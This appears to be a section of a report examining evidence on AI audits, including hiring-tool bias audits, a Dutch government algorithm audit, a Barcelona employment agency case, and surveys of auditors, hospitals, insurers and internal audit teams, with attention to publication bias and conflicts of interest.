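On the same day, HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. The audit can't have prompted that decision, because it began in April 2020 and HireVue had already dropped the feature from new tests in March, according to Maurer (2021), in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. HireVue said that facial analysis no longer added much to its analysis of language. The privacy group EPIC (2021) pointed out that it had filed a complaint about the company with the Federal Trade Commission a year before the announcement, and that HireVue acknowledged the public outcry. The complaint may have played a part in the decision.

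Brookings notes that academics with other sources of income did a more thorough hiring audit than ORCAA, a firm that depends on its clients. This fits the theory that who pays the auditor affects the audit, but the two audits could differ for many other reasons. For example, the academics had access to code that ORCAA did not examine, and they had a narrower question to answer.

### The Dutch government's algorithms

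The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and performance, chose nine algorithms used by public bodies and compared them with a set of basic requirements. Three met all the requirements, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The problems with the other six ranged from poor control over the algorithm's performance to bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. Computable reports that the police, the migration directorate of the justice ministry and the national identity data office all had algorithms that did not meet all the requirements.

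Nine algorithms are too few to estimate what share of government algorithms are sound. Even if the Court had picked the nine at random, the true share could be anywhere between about 7 and 70 per cent.

The minister responsible promised to work with the public bodies on the faults and to inform parliament about any further measures. The Court would have to retest the same six algorithms against the same requirements to find out whether the repairs worked, and it does not seem to have published such a test. Instead, it has looked at more systems, examining three algorithms a year in its regular audits, according to the Dutch interior ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris* (2025). Its 2026 report on the justice ministry includes a police algorithm called iTrechter.

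*Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (DutchNews, 2024) reports that public bodies in the Court's 2024 survey had not properly assessed the risks of about half of their AI systems. Many were still not doing this basic check two years after the first audit. The bodies examined in that audit may have improved while others did nothing, so the survey does not show that the audit failed.

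### Barcelona's employment agency

Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona Activa is the most detailed of these cases. An EU research project on fairness in recruitment supported it, and the agency cooperated. The funding limited the audit to bias, so it did not cover privacy or whether the system finds suitable candidates.

The agency fills vacancies in seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
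2. The agency assigns it to a member of staff.
3. That person turns the requirements into search terms.
4. They search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform.
5. The platform returns a list of profiles.
6. The same person picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

The audit calculated impact ratios for shortlisting, first overall and then separately by salary, contract, age and education. It also compared the agency's candidates with the city's workforce.

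Besides the gaps in full-time and mid-salary jobs, the audit found that the agency's process matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 a year lower than men's. This gap existed within 15 of 20 sectors, so it can't be explained only by women's tendency to work in different fields from men, which leads them to earn less across much of the economy. In real estate and architecture, women's share of candidates fell from 27 per cent of those matched to vacancies to 15 per cent of those shortlisted, while in health care it rose.

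The agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but this is weak evidence of a disparity because it had only 285 entries for them. It forwarded Spanish candidates about once in 200 entries, and at that rate there is nearly a one-in-four chance that none of 285 entries would be forwarded. The evidence from shortlisting is stronger, because non-binary candidates made the shortlist less than a third as often as men.

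Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives the share of records that lack a gender as 24 per cent, but it also gives more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together would be almost all of the 497,000. One figure may refer to people and the other to entries.

#### One tool or the whole process

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the tool alone would have missed these gaps. She imagines an auditor who compares only women's share of registered candidates with their share of hires, finds almost no difference and declares the system fair. She writes that an audit under New York's law would reach the same conclusion.

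The comparison is not clear-cut, because the share of women among those hired reflects the whole hiring process rather than the tool alone. An auditor of the tool would look at which candidates the platform returned and which it left out, but the agency kept no record of the second group. New York's auditors also calculate ratios at the stage where the tool is used, so they might have noticed a gap in shortlisting. Nobody has measured how much of the problem a test of TalentClue alone would have missed.

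There is still good reason to examine the whole process, because some of the risks lie outside the software's calculations. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency does not record when they do so. A member of staff could therefore exclude everyone over 54 with a single setting, undetected. This may be why the records contain nobody aged 55 or over, but somebody may instead have removed older people from the data before the audit. Testing the ranking formula could not show which explanation is correct.

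The paper recommends that the agency record its search terms and continuously monitor gaps between groups, but does not report any changes by the agency. The data end in September 2022, almost four years before publication, so even a prompt response to the paper would have come too late to help the candidates in the records.

### A system that its owner dropped

Amazon shut down its CV-screening tool after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, so the tool did not need to be measured again. This is the clearest case of a company abandoning a system after a check. Brookings adds that Amazon did not make the finding public, and that a Reuters reporter discovered it a few years later.

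The case is awkward evidence for third-party audits, because the company acted without an outside auditor or public pressure. But job applicants learned about it only by luck, and until then other companies building similar tools could not learn from the mistake.

### Which cases become public

Outsiders repeated the original test in only one of the five outside audits, *Gender Shades*, and the conditions were unusually favourable. The products were open to any customer, the test needed only photographs, and the companies could release a new version to all their customers at once. An outsider would need the agency's records to repeat the Barcelona audit and the company's code to repeat the Pymetrics audit. The improvement in face analysis is therefore weak evidence that audits of hiring tools lead to similar repairs.

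Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample of audits, and the bias depends on who decides whether to publish. Suppose academics carry out 100 uninvited audits and find a serious fault in 40. A fault makes a better paper, so they publish 30 of those 40 audits and only 6 of the other 60. Readers will see 36 audits, of which 83 per cent found a fault. Now suppose companies commission 100 audits with the same results, but publish 4 of the 40 bad ones and 36 of the 60 good ones. Readers will see 40 audits, of which only 10 per cent found a fault. These numbers are invented, but selective publication of this kind could make AI systems look worse than they are in uninvited audits and better than they are in commissioned ones, even if every auditor is honest and equally skilled.

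Selection also affects the evidence on repairs. Companies have a reason to announce the faults they fix, but can stay silent about private reports they ignore. Researchers are more likely to return to famous audits, which also put more pressure on companies. Larger collections, such as the survey by Birhane and colleagues, have the same problem because they can include only audits that somebody has made public.

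Auditors could reduce it by announcing an audit before they know the result, as medical researchers do when they register clinical trials. The Dutch audit had a similar advantage, because the Court reported on the three algorithms that passed as well as the six that failed. Pymetrics also gave up control over publication before the audit began, but a company that expected to fail would probably not have signed the contract.

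## What auditors and audited organisations report

Published audits rarely show what the auditor and the client argued about, which data the client held back, or what the client did afterwards, so researchers have interviewed and surveyed the people involved. Their answers are good evidence that a problem exists, such as a developer refusing to hand over records, but weaker evidence of how common it is, because people choose whether to take part. They are weaker still as evidence of whether audits work, because many respondents earn their living from audits.

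Most of the evidence comes from three academic studies. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed the field before New York City's hiring law took effect. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) draws on interviews with auditors in seven countries. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with auditors and other experts working under the New York law.

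| | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Schiff and colleagues | Groves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in 2022 | April to August 2022 | July 2023 to January 2024 |
| Sample | 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit, and 10 interviews | 34 people at 23 organisations | 17 people |
| Recruitment | Contacts at 189 organisations involved in auditing | LinkedIn, websites and the researchers' contacts; 100 invitations | Published audits, the researchers' contacts and interviewees' recommendations; 42 invitations |
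| Mostly missing | Regulators (3 responses) and people outside the US and Europe | Government bodies and campaign groups | Employers that use the tools |

Researchers have heard much less from audited organisations than from auditors. Only 5 of the 23 organisations in the study by Schiff and colleagues were included because they audited their own AI.

### Disagreements over scope and independence

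Under New York City's law, an employer needs an audit of a tool only if the tool counts heavily enough in its decisions. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues said this definition "creates huge loopholes". Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted it blamed lobbying by developers and large employers. Auditors also told the researchers that clients often began by asking whether an audit was worth the money.

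The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor does. Some prepared companies for an audit, while others calculated the impact ratios and wrote the report. A third group also advised clients on how to reduce bias, and a few certified that an audit had followed a proper method. An employer seeking help with the law could have received quite different services depending on which firm it asked.

The interviewees disagreed most about whether an auditor may also give advice. Some saw no conflict, and one said that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. Others pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors in the United States from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Two interviewees insisted that auditors must not advise, and so refused to call themselves auditors. They appear to work for the same organisation,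 so this may be one firm's policy rather than two independent opinions. They also said that advisory work paid better than auditing.

An adviser who has cleaned up a client's records knows their weaknesses but also has a reason to approve the result. Schiff and colleagues found a stronger form of this conflict of interest outside New York, where clients asked several auditors to build models themselves to improve accuracy or reduce bias.

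Groves and colleagues also heard that some employers had done early audits in-house because they considered another department independent. The city's rules do not allow this.

### Getting the data

The New York law puts the duty on the employer, but the developer often holds the records. One auditor described the developer as the only adversary in the process and said auditors had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what they needed. Two others, apparently from one firm, said confidentiality agreements between employers and developers blocked access. Groves and colleagues suggest that future laws put duties on developers too, which New York could not easily do because few developers are based in the city.

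In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, no internal auditors lacked access to data or technical details, compared with 58 per cent of contracted auditors and 50 per cent of uninvited ones. These percentages are each based on 16 people or fewer.

An auditor who gets the data still has to choose which records to use. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's guidance barely covered this, so a dishonest auditor could "pick rows that would give stellar results". Clients' attitudes were another obstacle. Some collected no data on sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tool could not be biased. Others shared little until the first results suggested a problem, and then gave full access. One auditor said that clients' first reaction to such results was to hope they had sent the wrong file.

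Interviewees said that some auditors guess applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids it. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is. Most published audits disclose that some applicants' sex or race is missing. The interviews suggest that the data in audits that disclose no gaps could sometimes be partly invented, though readers may trust those audits more.

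The auditor who warned about choosing rows also objected to how the law sets the comparison group. Analysts of discrimination traditionally decide which groups to compare before they look at the data. New York's rules require comparing every group with whichever one the tool selected most often, which nobody knows beforehand. The auditor thought this made it easier to present a biased tool as fair, but it can also make a fair tool look biased.

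Suppose a tool advances applicants from all groups at the same underlying rate of 50 per cent, and the audit covers 14 combinations of sex and race with 100 applicants each. By chance, the luckiest group will typically have a selection rate of about

$$
0.5 + 1.7\times\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.585,
$$

where 1.7 is roughly how many standard errors the highest of 14 results lies above the average. Any group with a rate below $0.8\times 0.585\approx 0.47$ then fails the four-fifths rule, and three or four of the 14 usually will.

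### Whether clients act on the findings

Of the auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed, 80 per cent had recommended changes that the organisation did not make. That figure would include an auditor who saw 49 of 50 recommendations carried out, so it does not show what share of recommendations organisations ignored. A better sign of weak follow-up is that 28 of 43 auditors said they had no commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time.

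Schiff and colleagues asked auditors how they measured success. Many had no specific measure, and some had not thought about the question. Others counted a finished report, better accuracy or a smaller gap between groups as success. One auditor described removing 20 features from a client's model, which left it with far less disparate impact. That result was reported by the person who did the work, and nobody outside tested the new model.

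Auditors also found it hard to check their own results later. One said that clients had stopped using several systems her firm had audited, and that in other cases the field had changed so much that the previous year's measures no longer made sense. The clients may have dropped the systems because of the audits, but they could equally have replaced them with newer products.

#### Publication and compulsory audits

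Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their work. Seven provided some documentation and only four linked to results. Many of the others cited confidentiality agreements. Yet 82 per cent of all respondents wanted the law to require at least some disclosure. Cathy O'Neil explained this gap by saying that if she demanded publication, clients "simply won't hire me". If the law required every client to publish, clients couldn't avoid publication by choosing another auditor.

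Support for compulsory audits was even higher, at 95 per cent, with 53 per cent of respondents wanting them for high-stakes systems only and 42 per cent for every AI system. This is weak evidence that compulsory audits would work, since the researchers had recruited people already involved in auditing, some of whom would gain customers. Respondents gave low priority to formal accreditation of auditors, which 75 of the 152 ranked last. Self-interest may partly explain this too, but accreditation could also exclude journalists and community groups who find faults without formal qualifications.

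These figures are now dated, and no later survey seems to have covered the whole field. In 2022, only 7 per cent of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. There are more standards now, but auditors' responsibilities are often still vague. More than half of the documents that *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviewed in 2026 did not specify who the auditor should be.

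### Checks inside organisations

An organisation can't audit systems it has lost track of. In interviews from 2022, Schiff and colleagues heard that many companies lacked a basic inventory of their models or could not trace the data behind them. Auditors spent much of their time encouraging clients to create these records, and one in Britain said her clients were "nowhere near ready" for an audit. No percentage was given, so we can't tell from these interviews how many deployers keep an inventory today.

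Some of the best figures on testing come from American hospitals. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, about 65 per cent used AI or other predictive models linked to their patient records, for example to predict patients' health risks. A study in Health Affairs found that 61 per cent of these hospitals had evaluated their models, according to MedTech Dive. The figure is 80 per cent if it includes every hospital that had tested at least some of its models for accuracy, and 63 per cent if it includes only those that had tested all or most of them. These different ways of counting probably explain most of the gap between 61 and 80 per cent.

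In the 2024 round, 79 per cent of the hospitals that used such models said they had checked at least some of them after putting them into use. The share that tested all or most models for bias rose from 44 to 57 per cent in a year. About one respondent in five did not know whether their hospital had tested for bias, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's computer systems. Only about half of all hospitals replied, and those that test may have been more willing to answer.

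Richer hospitals and members of larger groups tested AI more, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The researchers suggest that other hospitals may lack money or technical staff, underestimate the harm, or believe that nobody requires them to test. A duty to test would address the last reason, but a small rural hospital would still need help testing.

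In 2025, nearly 92 per cent of the health insurers surveyed by US state regulators said they had principles for governing AI, according to the regulators' association, NAIC. The survey covered 93 insurers in 16 states, as InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* reports, and did not include most small insurers. Yet nearly a third of health insurers did not regularly test their models for bias, according to Shadow AI Watch (2026). The regulators could learn more by asking each insurer for its latest test result.

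#### What internal auditors can do

The evidence on internal auditors comes mainly from companies with a commercial interest. Optro, which sells software to audit teams, surveyed more than 200 audit leaders around the world in 2025, when it was called AuditBoard, according to Radical Compliance's *Internal Audit in Tumultuous Times*. Only 28 per cent of the audit leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. Optro also found that 63 per cent of organisations had not defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI.

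The auditing firm Schellman surveyed 525 US professionals involved in AI governance and got more optimistic answers. *Schellman finds AI governance gap amid regulatory pressure* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 74 per cent believed their organisation was ready for an AI audit, though only 27 per cent called its governance fully mature. Optro had asked auditors about their own skills, while Schellman asked people who help to run AI governance how well it was going. Both companies benefit if readers conclude that their organisations need help.

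None of these figures shows how often internal auditors examine a particular AI system, or whether their findings change a decision. A useful survey would record what each organisation's last three internal audits of AI recommended and what managers had done in response six months later.

### Cost and capacity

Auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest barriers. But none of the three academic studies reports fees. The business group's estimate in the first section, hundreds of thousands of dollars, is a poor guide to the cost of a simple bias audit, which requires far less work than examining a whole company.

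The audits that Schiff and colleagues heard about took from a few weeks to more than a year, depending partly on how quickly clients produced data. This range makes it hard to estimate how many auditors a new law would require. If 1,000 employers each needed a yearly audit that occupied two people for four weeks, about 175 full-time auditors could do them all. If each audit occupied two people for six months, the work would require about 1,000.

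There seems to be no reliable count of qualified AI auditors to compare with these numbers. Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people connected with AI auditing in 2022, but that list included researchers, campaigners and regulators.

Many internal audit departments have less money for new work. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* surveyed 373 heads of internal audit between October and December 2025. Thirty per cent said their funding was insufficient, up from 22 per cent a year earlier, and 19 per cent had their budgets cut. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*, 18 per cent lost staff, almost as many as in 2009, after the financial crisis.

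About 40 per cent of audit departments in financial services had budget increases, compared with only 10 per cent in the public sector. Banks can therefore expand their AI audits more easily than government agencies can.

A tight budget may also affect what auditors examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audit options for companies that develop the most advanced AI. They judge that testing a model requires scarce specialists and gives results that soon go out of date, whereas a review of committees and decision-making costs less and stays valid for longer. These judgements rest on reasoning rather than measured costs. If they also hold for organisations that deploy AI, an audit department with little money will tend to review procedures rather than test the model.

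### Comparing the interviews with the published audits

Groves and colleagues found 19 published audits that claimed to relate to the New York law. Wright and colleagues found a similar number, 18, at 391 employers. Five of the 19 came from developers, which the law does not require to publish anything. Groves and colleagues describe compliance as extremely low, but null compliance makes it impossible to establish the true rate.

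In interviews, auditors described clients who were shocked by evidence of bias, but Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Both can be true if clients with bad results fixed their tools before publishing or kept the audits private. Nine of the 17 interviewees mentioned the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients, even though the New York law sets no minimum ratio. Clients who treat 0.8 as a pass mark have a reason to improve a tool that falls short, but also to choose more flattering data or not to publish.

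Some auditors also reported benefits that impact ratios don't measure. One said that the audit gave a client's staff a single document describing its AI system and shared terms for discussing it. Another saw the law as a "golden opportunity" to change how clients work. These auditors sell the services that clients buy when they decide to change, so researchers should ask the clients' recruiters the same questions, since they would know whether staff still use the document a year later.
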